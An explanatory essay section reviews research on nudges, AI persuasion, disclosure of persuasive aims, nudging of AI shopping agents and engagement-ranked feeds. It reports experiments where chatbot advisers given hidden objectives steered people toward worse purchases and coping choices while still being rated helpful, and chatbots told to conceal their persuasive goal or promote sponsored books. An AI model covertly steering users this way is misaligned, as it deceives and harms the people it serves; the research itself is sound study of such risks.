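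Researchers have since begun pooling meta-analyses. One such analysis, described in Stehlík's *Signal vs. Noise* (2025), combined 14 meta-analyses covering more than 1,600 studies and about 30 million people. The average effect was small, and after correction for publication bias it was indistinguishable from zero. Most of the 14 were of low or critically low quality, and the researchers found no reliable way to tell which kinds of nudge work.

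Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, combined 269 meta-analyses of nudges, boosts, financial incentives and other measures. The average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction. The corrected effect is small but clearly above zero, though it isn't an estimate for nudges alone because it covers all these measures.

Narrower reviews avoid some of the problems of averaging unlike things, but their results are often no better. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* covers 89 studies of messages meant to improve people's health by telling them how others behave. After correction, the messages had no effect on average. A meta-analysis of climate measures aimed at households was similarly discouraging. The statistic Ruth's assistant invented about other people is a social norms message,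 so it may not even work.

### Learning what works on one person

Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Generalizability of Choice Architecture Interventions* that the same nudge can work well in one setting and fail or backfire in another, and that nobody can reliably predict which will happen. An AI assistant might not need to predict this, because it could try several nudges on Ruth and keep the ones that work.

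The stronger a nudge is, the easier it is to test. Suppose Ruth orders late on half of all nights, and a message would cut that to 40 percent. If the assistant sent the message on a random half of nights and compared them with the rest, it would need about 770 nights, or more than two years, to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. If the message cut her late orders to 20 percent of nights, about 70 nights would be enough.

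An assistant that learns only from Ruth will therefore find the strong influences on her long before the weak ones, and a message about her father's diabetes may well be one of the strong ones. It could learn faster by pooling her data with other people's, but it would then be relying on averages again. Its figures might also be wrong if they covered only one app, because Ruth could easily switch to a different delivery company. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) examines substitution as one reason nudges have different effects at scale.

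### Advisers with a hidden objective

Unlike a nudge on a menu, a chatbot can answer questions. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how far a chatbot could lead people toward a bad choice. A revised version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in September 2026.

In the study, 233 people each made three decisions. Some chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothing store. Others decided how to handle low self-esteem, a fight with a close friend and criticism at work. Each decision came with a description of an imagined user's needs and four options, one of which was best. The worse purchases included a product that didn't exist, one that was over budget, and one with a low price but an expensive subscription. The worse ways of coping were withdrawal, venting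 and self-blame.

Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI adviser for at least ten turns, and rated them again. All the advisers ran on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, and had the participant's answers to a personality questionnaire. The neutral adviser had instructions to help the user. A second had a hidden objective, expressed as a score. It earned 100 points if the user ended up preferring a particular bad option, 50 for either of the other bad ones, and none for the best. A third had the same objective and a list of manipulation tactics drawn from psychology.

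According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), which summarizes the PNAS version, the hidden objective multiplied the odds of preferring a worse option by roughly five to eight. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so they can grow much faster than the chance. In the earlier version, for example, 12.8 percent of decisions about emotional problems moved toward a worse option with the neutral adviser and 42.3 percent did with the adviser that had only a hidden objective, so the share slightly more than tripled while the odds rose fivefold. In the PNAS version, the largest increases were 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for emotional problems.

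Adding the list of tactics made no reliable difference. A company that rewarded its adviser for selling a subscription could therefore get a manipulative adviser without asking for one. Similarly, the engineers who asked only for fewer late orders might get the guilt message.

Most participants thought the advisers with hidden objectives were helpful. Among those discussing purchases, 97.5 percent said the neutral adviser was helpful, compared with 86.8 percent for the adviser that had a hidden objective but did not use the tactics, and 78.9 percent for the one that used them. For emotional problems, the figures were 87.2, 86.5 and 75.6 percent, respectively. Some participants mentioned unprompted that the adviser seemed to have a motive of its own. This was most common among people who discussed purchases with the adviser that used the tactics, 28.9 percent of whom mentioned it.

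User satisfaction is a poor test of whether an adviser has a hidden objective. Suppose half of all shopping advisers have a hidden objective but no special tactics, and users rate advisers as these participants did. A user who finds her adviser helpful can then lower her estimate that it has a hidden objective only from 50 percent to 47 percent (86.8 / (86.8 + 97.5)). For an adviser on emotional problems, her estimate would barely change. A developer therefore can't show that its steering is benign by pointing to satisfied users. Users' judgments that they are "better off, as judged by themselves" have the same weakness if the users don't know what the adviser was trying to do.

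The experiment is probably better evidence about satisfaction than about how far people would go in real life. Participants made hypothetical decisions for an imagined user, so their own money and friendships weren't at stake. The products had no brand names, so nobody could look up a review. Sabour and colleagues didn't test an adviser that disclosed its objective. Researchers have studied disclosure mainly with ordinary nudges, as in the meta-analysis by Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*.

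Influence can also help. In the earlier version, 31.7 percent of purchase decisions moved to the best option after a conversation with the neutral adviser, compared with about 5 percent for the other two advisers.

### AI against expert persuaders

Sabour and colleagues compared AI advisers with one another. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who are good at persuasion. Its four experiments, first reported in June, covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

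In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. The AI persuaders were models from several companies, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The human experts included world champion debaters, who chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. The table shows the average movement toward the persuader's side, compared with the movement among people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

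| Persuader | Movement, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and length | About 10 |
| AI | About 13 to 14 |

The debaters' coaching involved eight hours of practicing against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. This narrowed the gap between them and the AI but didn't close it.

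The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly the debaters' pace and length. Normally it replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. With the limits in place, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims very closely predicted how persuasive the conversations were.

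Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was wrong. The assistant's forty-minute argument with Ruth passes El-Sayed and colleagues' scheme because its facts are accurate. But if false claims would have persuaded her just as much, she may be responding to the number of points rather than their quality.

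A limit on length and speed would be easy to build into Ruth's assistant, but it would remove only part of its influence, since the slowed AI was still as persuasive as a coached debating champion.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and then decided how much of a real £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI got more people to give, but most of its advantage came from larger gifts by those who gave.

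About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the same people another £1 and detected no effect of either the AI or the canvassers on their donations. The effects on political attitudes had mostly faded too. Among those who answered again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4.

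### Steering toward a goal the user has set

AI steering could affect Ruth more or less strongly than it affected the participants in these experiments. They heard arguments for positions that researchers had assigned, whereas Ruth already agrees that she should stop ordering late, so 37 more reasons may not help her much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behavior were uncorrelated, and in which conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to act. In their donation experiment, they instructed the AI to explain what a gift would achieve. The corresponding message for Ruth might be about how she would feel in the morning.

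Her assistant can also talk to her every night, so it could keep renewing an effect that would otherwise fade within months, although she might equally learn to ignore it. Hackenburg and colleagues identify the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

Answering it for someone like Ruth would require a long field trial in which people set their own goals, and none of the experiments described above was one. The trial could randomly assign people an AI assistant or a plain reminder, record what they did for a year, and count those who gave up along with those who stayed. If the plain reminder works nearly as well, there is little to gain from letting a system study people's weak moments. The trial would also have to ask people at the end whether they still wanted the goal, and whether they approved of the methods after learning what they were.

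Save More Tomorrow, which did not use AI, is an encouraging precedent. But saving through a payroll deduction takes one decision, after which inertia keeps people saving, whereas Ruth has to resist the noodles every night.

### When an AI agent is nudged

Ruth could avoid the nightly struggle by having the assistant order her groceries at six. The store's choice architecture would then no longer influence her directly, but it may influence the assistant. She would have trouble using her freedom to refuse, because she would see the groceries but not how the store had nudged the assistant.

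AI agents are easy to nudge. In *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (PNAS, June 2026), Cherep et al. gave leading models a decision task designed for people and tested defaults, suggestions, highlighted information and nudges calculated to help the chooser. Cues that shifted human choices slightly had much larger effects on the models, and could improve or worsen the outcome. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't reliably help. Some newer reasoning models came closer to human levels of sensitivity, but they did so inconsistently and required considerable computation.

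More reasoning may not protect AI agents from every nudge. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) sent 3,600 agents, running on six models, to a simulated online grocery store to pick one product from each of six categories. Some agents found a product already selected, and others saw a message about what other people chose. With more reasoning, the agents were less influenced by the default but more influenced by the message. A reasoning agent may treat other shoppers' choices as evidence, as Levy thinks people sensibly do, but a store can exploit that by choosing what to report.

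Sellers may already be adapting to AI agents. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) coined the term "mecha-nudge" for a change in how options are presented that influences AI agents without making the choice materially worse for people. For example, a seller might add "high customer satisfaction" to a listing. A shopper who can read the reviews would ignore the phrase, but an agent might not. Sellers can do this unintentionally, by copying listings that sell well.

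Frey and Ethayarajh looked for mecha-nudges in more than six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace for independent sellers. They had an AI model decide whether to select each product, then trained a second model to predict those decisions with and without the listing's text. They used the improvement in predictions to measure how much usable information the text contained about what an agent would do. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, this information increased by 0.143 bits per listing, more than 40 percent of the largest possible increase. One bit is enough to give the result of a fair coin toss. They also tested people on the listings and found little or no change in how much information people could use.

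Frey and Ethayarajh report that the increase wasn't just a result of sellers using AI to write their listings, and that it didn't appear in categories such as art, where buyers dislike signs of AI. After ChatGPT's release, but not before, listings with more of this information also sold better, judging by their number of reviews. The data are observational, so they can't show that the wording caused the sales. A more predictable decision also isn't necessarily a favorable one, because clearer text can make it easier for an agent to reject a product.

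## Whether disclosed nudges still work and what the public accepts

Telling people about a nudge seems a simple way to make it more respectful, especially to those who think manipulation has to be hidden. But disclosure would defeat the nudge's purpose if it stopped the nudge from working.

### Bovens's conjecture

The philosopher Luc Bovens expected disclosure to weaken nudges, writing in *The Ethics of Nudge* (2008) that such techniques "work best in the dark". He gives the example of a car buyer who adds an expensive radio on the day of purchase but would never spend that much on the same radio a day later. Once somebody points this out, people try to be more consistent. Bovens thought cafeteria customers might do the same if they learned why the healthy food came first.

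He distinguished between a government announcing that it uses nudges in general and making each particular nudge visible to the people it affects. A general announcement isn't enough, because a government could also announce that it will put subliminal images in television programs. Viewers couldn't notice any particular image, so in agreeing to the policy they would be "signing a blank check". At the other extreme, a sign beside the food explaining the whole arrangement might stop the nudge from working.

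Bovens's compromise was that a watchful person must be able to spot each nudge and see what it is for, so that she can complain if the government goes too far. The cafeteria passes this test without a sign, since anyone who looks can see that the fruit comes first.

### Experiments on ordinary nudges

In 2023 Sunstein and Patrik Michaelsen reviewed the experiments on defaults and concluded that Bovens's conjecture "has been falsified" as far as behavior is concerned. Bruns and colleagues then compared disclosed and undisclosed nudges by pooling 117 effects from 23 publications, with 15,855 participants. On average, disclosure slightly increased compliance with the nudge (g = 0.12, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples). If compliance follows a bell curve, the average person who got a disclosed nudge complied more than 55 percent of people who got an undisclosed one did. Disclosure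 had no detectable effect on people's intentions or on what they thought of the nudge.

The gain in compliance from disclosing a nudge may not be real. Small studies tended to report bigger gains than large ones, which can be a sign of publication bias. Two methods of correcting for this gave estimates of −0.09 and −0.04, neither distinguishable from zero. A third gave 0.40, and Bruns and colleagues cite evidence that this method does better when studies vary as much as these do. The corrections disagree too much to settle whether the gain is real. In the studies that included a group with no nudge, disclosed and undisclosed nudges worked about equally well.

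About 88 percent of the effects concerned defaults, so the meta-analysis provides little evidence about reminders or rearranged menus. Only two effects were measured in the field, both at the same take-away counter in a Dutch hospital.

*Cueing healthier alternatives for take-away* (Cheung, Gillebaart and colleagues, 2019) reports that experiment, which ran for seven weeks. The researchers kept the fruit behind the counter, out of customers' reach, in the first week and put it beside the cash register in the second. They moved it back for four weeks, then returned it to the register for the last week with a sign reading "We help you make healthy choices". Customers bought 90 pieces of fruit in the first week, 156 in the second and 164 in the last, so the sign doesn't seem to have put them off.

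But the sign gave only the purpose of the nudge and didn't mention that anyone had moved the fruit, and nobody checked whether customers read it. Fruit made up 39 percent of combined fruit and confectionery sales in the first week and 54 percent in each of the two nudged weeks. A bigger problem is that it also averaged 53 percent in the four weeks between them, when it was back behind the counter. Cheung and her colleagues suggest that the effect of the first nudge may have carried over. If so, the last week's sales don't show that the disclosed nudge did anything. The second field effect is for a display of healthy bread rolls, which had no significant effect on sales even without a sign.

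A newer field experiment found that a nudge worked much better when it was disclosed. Celis, Dirix and colleagues (2025), in *Defaults at Work*, raised the adjustable desks in a Belgian government office to standing height every night. Employees stood 1.82 percent of the time before the change, 4.93 percent when nobody explained it, and 11.25 percent when the researchers did. However, the explained version always came second and added a sign asking people to leave their desks raised, so the further increase may have come from the request or from employees getting used to the desks.

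### Why the experiments are hard to interpret

A disclosure can influence people through its tone, or because someone bothered to write it, as well as through what it reveals. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, found this problem throughout the research. In *Transparent by choice*, Paunov, Vogel and colleagues (2022) preselected an option on a website where people chose which study to take part in. Some people read an explanation that the researchers said they were giving voluntarily, and others read one that they said the law required. When both versions were equally prominent, 71 percent kept the default after the voluntary explanation and 53 percent after the compulsory one, compared with 44 percent of those who got no explanation. Both versions gave the purpose of the default, so transparency alone can't account for the difference between 71 and 53 percent.

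Participants often don't understand disclosures. Michaelsen reports that in several studies, only about half or fewer correctly answered simple questions about the nudge. But in one study, 71 percent of students noticed a default that nobody had disclosed. If many people who are told about a nudge miss it, and many who aren't told notice it anyway, the two groups will behave alike even if awareness affects how people respond.

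In these studies, the researcher is usually the one doing the nudging, often to get participants to answer extra questions for no pay. Participants who depend on researchers' approval for their income may take a disclosure as an instruction. The stakes are also usually low. Michaelsen still thinks that if disclosure made people strongly object to nudges, the studies would have shown it. Among experiments on defaults with real consequences, he found only one in which disclosure weakened the nudge, cutting the share of people who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity from 62 to 50 percent.

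### Disclosing what a chatbot is trying to do

Disclosure can have a much larger effect on a conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. It was instructed to persuade people with facts and evidence without revealing this goal. One group got no disclosure. A second saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. A third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would take and the order to conceal its purpose.

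People moved 12.6 points out of 100 toward the chatbot's position without any disclosure, 13.1 with the label, and 6.3 with the instructions. The label probably made no difference because at least 98 percent of each group knew they had been talking to an AI. The label's lack of effect fits an earlier experiment, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), which compared written messages labeled as the work of an AI or of a human expert with unlabeled ones.

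People who saw the instructions argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign, though they weren't significantly angrier. They didn't cut the conversation short, so they seem to have resisted the arguments rather than just avoided them. Some of the resistance may have been a reaction to the order to conceal, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr didn't test this separately. An assistant like Ruth's would have no such order to disclose, and it would pursue a goal she had given it.

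Less specific warnings have done worse. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book to keep from a catalog in which a randomly selected fifth of the books were sponsored. When a search engine listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4 percent of people chose one, compared with 61.2 percent when a chatbot was instructed to promote them. When people were warned that the chatbot would promote some books, and those books were labeled "Sponsored", 55.5 percent still chose one, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

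Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar. After Salvi and colleagues explained the experiment and showed participants which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points. It fell just as much among people who had seen the warning and the labels all along. Some of them evidently hadn't understood the labels, or hadn't realized how hard the chatbot was pushing.

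Warnings also failed in two experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. As people wrote about social issues, an AI offered biased suggestions for completing their sentences, and their opinions moved toward its position whether or not the researchers warned them. But in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) found that people doing a medical task followed fewer incorrect suggestions when the researchers stressed how often the AI was wrong. That warning may be easier to use because a medical recommendation can be plainly wrong, while a suggested ending to a sentence about a social issue only favors one side.

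### If people are told and nothing changes

Suppose the delivery app puts soup at the top of the screen with the line "Here because you wanted to stop ordering late", and Ruth heats up the soup as often as she did without the line. This result could reflect well or badly on the nudge.

On the favorable reading, the nudge never depended on her ignorance. She could have objected and didn't, perhaps because she wanted the soup. de Ridder, Kroese and van Gestel (2021) support this reading in *Nudgeability*, where they review the evidence and conclude that nudges still work when disclosed but can't get people to do something they don't want. A study that Michaelsen describes also supports it. People who imagined buying an apartment chose fewer luxury extras when they learned that the extras were the default, but disclosure didn't change how many environmentally friendly extras they chose. They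 seem to have resisted the default that served the seller and accepted the one they approved of.

On the unfavorable reading, the nudge works on Ruth even if she knows about it, as an optical illusion still fools people who have measured the lines. Bovens makes a similar point about rearranging his own fridge when he is on a diet. He freely decides to rearrange it, but when he later takes the carrots because they are in front, he isn't acting on a reason. If knowing about a nudge doesn't help Ruth resist it, the disclosure has informed her without giving her any more control. De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, argue that the link between noticing a nudge and being able to resist it is weak at best. For example, someone who hates soup will ignore it without noticing that anyone moved it.

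The two readings imply different behavior from people who don't share the goal. If a disclosed nudge respects people's judgment, Jane, who is content with her cake, should be more likely to ignore it once she knows its purpose, while Ruth should respond as before. An average across everyone could hide this difference, so researchers need to ask people what they want before nudging them. Even on the unfavorable reading, disclosure has some value, because Ruth can't complain about the nudge or switch it off unless she knows it exists.

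### What people say they accept

Surveys by Lucia Reisch and Sunstein found that solid majorities in Europe and the United States favor nudges. People generally prefer open nudges to less obvious ones. In one American survey, giving employees information about a basic medical plan was more popular than enrolling them by default. Michaelsen points out that such comparisons don't isolate openness, since people may simply prefer information to defaults.

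In *Public acceptance of default nudges to promote healthy and sustainable food choices*, Lemken, Wahnschafft and Eggers (2023) came closer by asking people about two versions of the same policy. They surveyed 451 Germans and analyzed answers from 409, who rated each version from −3 (full rejection) to +3 (full acceptance). The table shows the average ratings.

| Aim | Original version | Average | Revised version | Average |
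|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less meat | Vegetarian menu on the table; guests fetch the menu with meat from the counter | −0.01 | One menu, with vegetarian dishes on the first page | 1.51 |
| Climate-friendly groceries | Online cart arrives already filled; shoppers remove items one by one | 0.03 | Shoppers choose whether to have the cart filled, and can empty it with one click | 0.86 |
| Less butter | Guests have to ask a waiter | 0.25 | Butter is on the buffet but hard to reach | 0.13 |
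| Lighter side dishes | Lighter dishes in bold type | 1.44 | Calorie information beside every dish | 1.66 |
| Support for dairy farmers | Donation added to the price of milk unless shoppers object | 0.99 | Cashier asks whether to add the donation | 0.97 |

The vegetarian menu and the pre-filled cart divided people most. Between 22 and 23 percent completely rejected each one, and about a fifth completely accepted it. Making them easier to refuse made both far more popular. The more a policy seemed to limit freedom of choice, the less people accepted it, and this perceived limit affected acceptance more than whether they thought the policy would work.

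An assistant that fills Ruth's grocery basket at six would be much like the pre-filled cart, so it should ideally ask first and let her empty the basket in one tap. But people may mind a nudge less than they expect to. De Ridder and colleagues describe a study in which people who only imagined a nudge expected it to reduce their autonomy, while people who experienced the same nudge didn't report feeling less autonomous.

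### Why a majority can't consent for Ruth

Someone who approves of a nudging policy is judging how an institution should treat people in general, which is different from giving it permission to nudge her. As Sugden suspected, a voter may like healthy defaults for other people but not want any herself. Bovens raised the same problem about elections. If a majority votes for a government that promises to nudge, the minority still hasn't consented, whereas someone who knowingly takes a job at a paternalistic company has.

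In *Nudging against consent is effective but lowers welfare*, Gerver, Banerjee and John (2024) explained nudges to 1,518 UK citizens and asked whether they consented to being nudged. Seventy-one percent consented and 29 percent refused. The researchers then nudged everyone, including those who had refused, by setting a default donation of £2 when participants decided how much of £10 to give to charity.

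Those who had consented gave £4.50 on average and those who had refused gave £4.10, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Gerver and colleagues conclude that the nudge worked equally well on both groups. But everyone was given a default, so the experiment can't show how much the nudge changed either group's donations.

The evidence about feelings is clearer. When Gerver and colleagues told participants what the researchers had done, those who had refused reported more resentment, by 1.3 points on a 0-to-10 scale, and less happiness, by about 1.6 points. The people who refused may have differed from the others to begin with, but the gaps remained when the researchers compared people with similar views and backgrounds. Hardly anyone in either group wanted to change their donation, so a charity looking only at the money would not have noticed these differences in feeling.

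A poll of these participants would show strong public support for nudging. But if a government relied on that poll to set a default for ten million similar people, it would nudge 2.9 million who would have said no. Governments often have to choose one default for everyone, and a majority may be the best guide they have. An AI assistant can ask each user instead, so Ruth's assistant doesn't need to rely on what most people would accept.

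### What an AI system could disclose

Personalized nudges are harder to notice than a cafeteria layout. Ruth sees only her own screen, so when the soup appears at the top, she can't tell whether other people see it there too or whether the system put it there because she has had a bad day. Even if she is watchful, she may not be able to spot the nudge unless the system tells her about it. A line in the settings saying that the app "personalizes your experience" helps her no more than a government's general announcement that it uses nudges.

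In his notes on the limits of nudge ethics, Hansen calls a nudge transparent if the people it affects can work out who designed it, what it is meant to achieve and how it works. Following this definition, Ruth's assistant could tell her that it had rearranged the menu, that it did so because she wanted to stop ordering late, and that it had used her past orders to decide which nights to do it. A button that restored the menu's usual order would also give her an easy way to resist the nudge.

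The assistant may be unable to explain why a particular message works on her, but it could still record what it changed, what data it used and what it was trying to increase or reduce. Recording that aim may matter most, because it would show whether the assistant was rewarded for fewer late orders or for more sales. A company could lie about the aim, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures of purpose to be binding and open to audit.

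Explaining every nudge as it happens would soon become tiresome, and Ruth might stop reading. Telling her only afterward could lower her opinion of the assistant. In some of the studies Michaelsen reviewed, people thought worse of whoever had set a default when they found out about it only later. The assistant could avoid both problems by describing its methods before it starts and sending her a summary each week.

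The summary would be useful because people are bad at judging what has influenced them. In *First Impressions* (2026), people ranked AI summaries as the more influential source in their decisions about half as often as the summaries were. The study suggests showing users afterward which source had influenced them more. Ruth's assistant could do this by reporting what it had learned from testing its nudges on random nights. She could then decide whether to keep the 11:20 message about her father, knowing why it came at that hour and how much difference it made.

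## Feeds ranked by stated preferences instead of engagement

Social media feeds steer far more people than any assistant like Ruth's, and they usually learn what to show from engagement, such as clicks, viewing time, likes and shares. People often do things they say they don't want to do, so a feed could instead rank posts by what its users say they want. Researchers have built experimental feeds that do this, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has begun using survey answers to help rank videos.

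### How a recommender ranks posts

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes the system that selects videos for one of China's largest short-video apps. When a user opens the app or swipes for more, the system narrows billions of videos to several million candidates. It uses an embedding, a numerical summary of her tastes inferred from her past behavior, to predict how long she would watch each candidate and whether she would like or share it. It then combines these predictions into a score, weighting each according to the company's business goals, and sends the 10 to 20 highest-scoring videos to her phone. A typical user gets about 400 videos a day and watches about 120 of them for five seconds or more.

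A system that ranks posts by engagement learns what tempts people along with what interests them, because the data look the same in both cases. Someone may linger on a post because she values it or because she can't look away. Even a deliberate click can be misleading. Meta mentions, in an account of Facebook's "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons, that some users like a post and then ask to see less.

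### Chips and salad

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a feed to a party host whose guest has just emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, even though she hopes he will move it out of reach. If she had finished a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably be fine.

Their mathematical model gives each user two decision-makers. System 2 looks ahead, and system 1 reacts to whatever is on the screen. After each item, system 2 wants to continue with probability *q*. While it is interested, an item gives the user an average value of *v* and costs her *W*, the value of whatever else she could be doing. Once system 2 has had enough, system 1 may keep her scrolling anyway, because each item hooks it with probability *p*. During this second phase she still pays *W* per item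 but gets nothing in return. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's "moreishness". On average:

Items per session = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Suppose *W* is 1 and *v* is 1.5. The table shows what happens when a platform makes its content interesting for longer or more moreish.

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Items per session | Net benefit |
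|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| More lasting interest | 0.93 | 0 | About 14 | About 7 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.90 | 0.83 | About 15 | About 0 |

Both kinds of change can lengthen the session from 10 items to 14, so a platform that measures only session length can't tell which one it has made. If it keeps making the feed more moreish, engagement peaks when the user's benefit reaches zero, and beyond that point she stops visiting.

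The platform in this model tries only to make its users happy, but fails because it mistakes what they do for what they want, so better motives would not be enough. If the more tempting posts are also more valuable, increasing moreishness can raise both engagement and benefit to users, up to a point. The model also assumes that system 2's preferences are the real ones, which Infante and his colleagues would dispute.

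### Recommending what people would ideally read

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, built recommenders for both actual and ideal preferences. They first asked 898 people how much they would "actually" and "ideally" want to read each of 52 news articles. They then used the answers to train models to predict a person's actual and ideal ratings of ten of these articles from how likely she said she was to read the other 42 now or save them for later.

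In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants responded to the 42 articles, and each then got one recommendation from the remaining ten. Each participant was randomly assigned to get the article the models predicted she would most actually want, the one they predicted she would most ideally want, or a random pick from the ten. The ideal recommender was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, while the actual recommender was more likely to suggest a story about a salacious paternity scandal. The two recommenders would have picked the same article for many people, so the main comparison covers the 2,504 for whom their picks differed. The table shows average ratings on a seven-point scale, except in the first and last rows.

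| Outcome | Actual | Ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

Participants clicked less on ideal recommendations and enjoyed them less, but thought more highly of them and of the company. They chose between the recommended article and a random one from the ten, and nearly half the people offered the article they supposedly most wanted chose the random one. The models were fairly crude. Their top pick was among a person's own top three in at least 55 percent of cases, compared with 30 percent for a random pick.

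After choosing, everyone had to read the recommended article, whether or not they had wanted it, so the ratings didn't come only from people who liked the look of an article. The gains in feeling better off and in time well spent didn't depend on what people had chosen.

The experiment is good evidence that people can want one article and think better of another, but weaker evidence that a feed ranked by their ideal preferences would improve their lives. Each person read only one article and rated it right afterward. Someone might say that finance tips made her better off because they are supposed to, and nobody checked whether she saved money. Khambatta and colleagues also chose the ten articles partly because people's actual and ideal ratings of them differed so much, so the two recommenders would probably agree more often in an ordinary feed.

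### Who sets the weight

A feed doesn't have to choose between the two kinds of preference, because it can mix them. Suppose a reader rates article A at 80 for how much she actually wants to read it and 30 for how much she ideally would. She rates article B at 50 and 75. If ideal preferences get a weight of *w* and actual preferences get the rest:

Score of A = 80(1 − *w*) + 30*w* = 80 − 50*w*

Score of B = 50(1 − *w*) + 75*w* = 50 + 25*w*

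B ranks above A when *w* is more than 0.4. At *w* = 0.3, A scores 65 and B scores 57.5. At *w* = 0.5, A scores 55 and B scores 62.5. The reader's preferences are the same in both cases, so whoever sets *w* decides which article she sees first. A company that set it to 0.35 could truthfully advertise that its feed takes her ideals into account, and she would still see A first.

To discover this, an outsider would need to know the scales as well as the published weight, or see which articles changed places. If the company recorded ideal preferences on a scale from 0 to 50 instead of 0 to 100, A would score 15 and B 37.5, and B would need a weight of more than 57 percent to win.

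The obvious alternative is to give readers a slider that controls what their feed shows. Khambatta and colleagues suggest something similar, letting people ask for more about retirement savings and less celebrity gossip, whatever their clicks might imply. This would let readers decide, but they might set the slider differently at noon than late at night, for the same reasons that any stated goal is an uncertain guide.

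### Political posts

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter and found a drawback to giving readers what they ask for in politics. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They then mixed the two sets together and asked each user questions about the tweets.

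The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the most recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward either the reader's political opponents or the reader's own side, by 0.24. They also left readers feeling worse about their opponents. When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but its political choices lower, by 0.18. So the common complaint that engagement ranking shows people things they don't want holds for political tweets, but not for tweets overall.

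Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored roughly 20 tweets for each user, giving a tweet 1 if she wanted more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't want more, and kept the top ten. These tweets expressed more happiness, less anger and less partisanship than those in Twitter's feed. But partisanship fell almost entirely because tweets by the other side were removed, and hostility fell almost entirely because attacks on the user's own side were removed. Attacks on her opponents were about as common as in Twitter's feed.

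The simulated feed gave people what they said they wanted, which was to hear less from their opponents. Any harm falls partly on other people, so a test of whether users are better off by their own judgment can miss it. When tweets had the same score, Milli and colleagues tried favoring those that expressed no hostility toward either political side instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostility without giving readers more tweets from their own side. The rule reflects the designers' view of what is good for society, but it only breaks ties, so it never overrides a preference the reader has expressed.

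A real platform might do better, because it could look for civil tweets from the other side. Milli and colleagues had only about 20 tweets per person to work with, and Twitter's engagement algorithm had picked about half of them.

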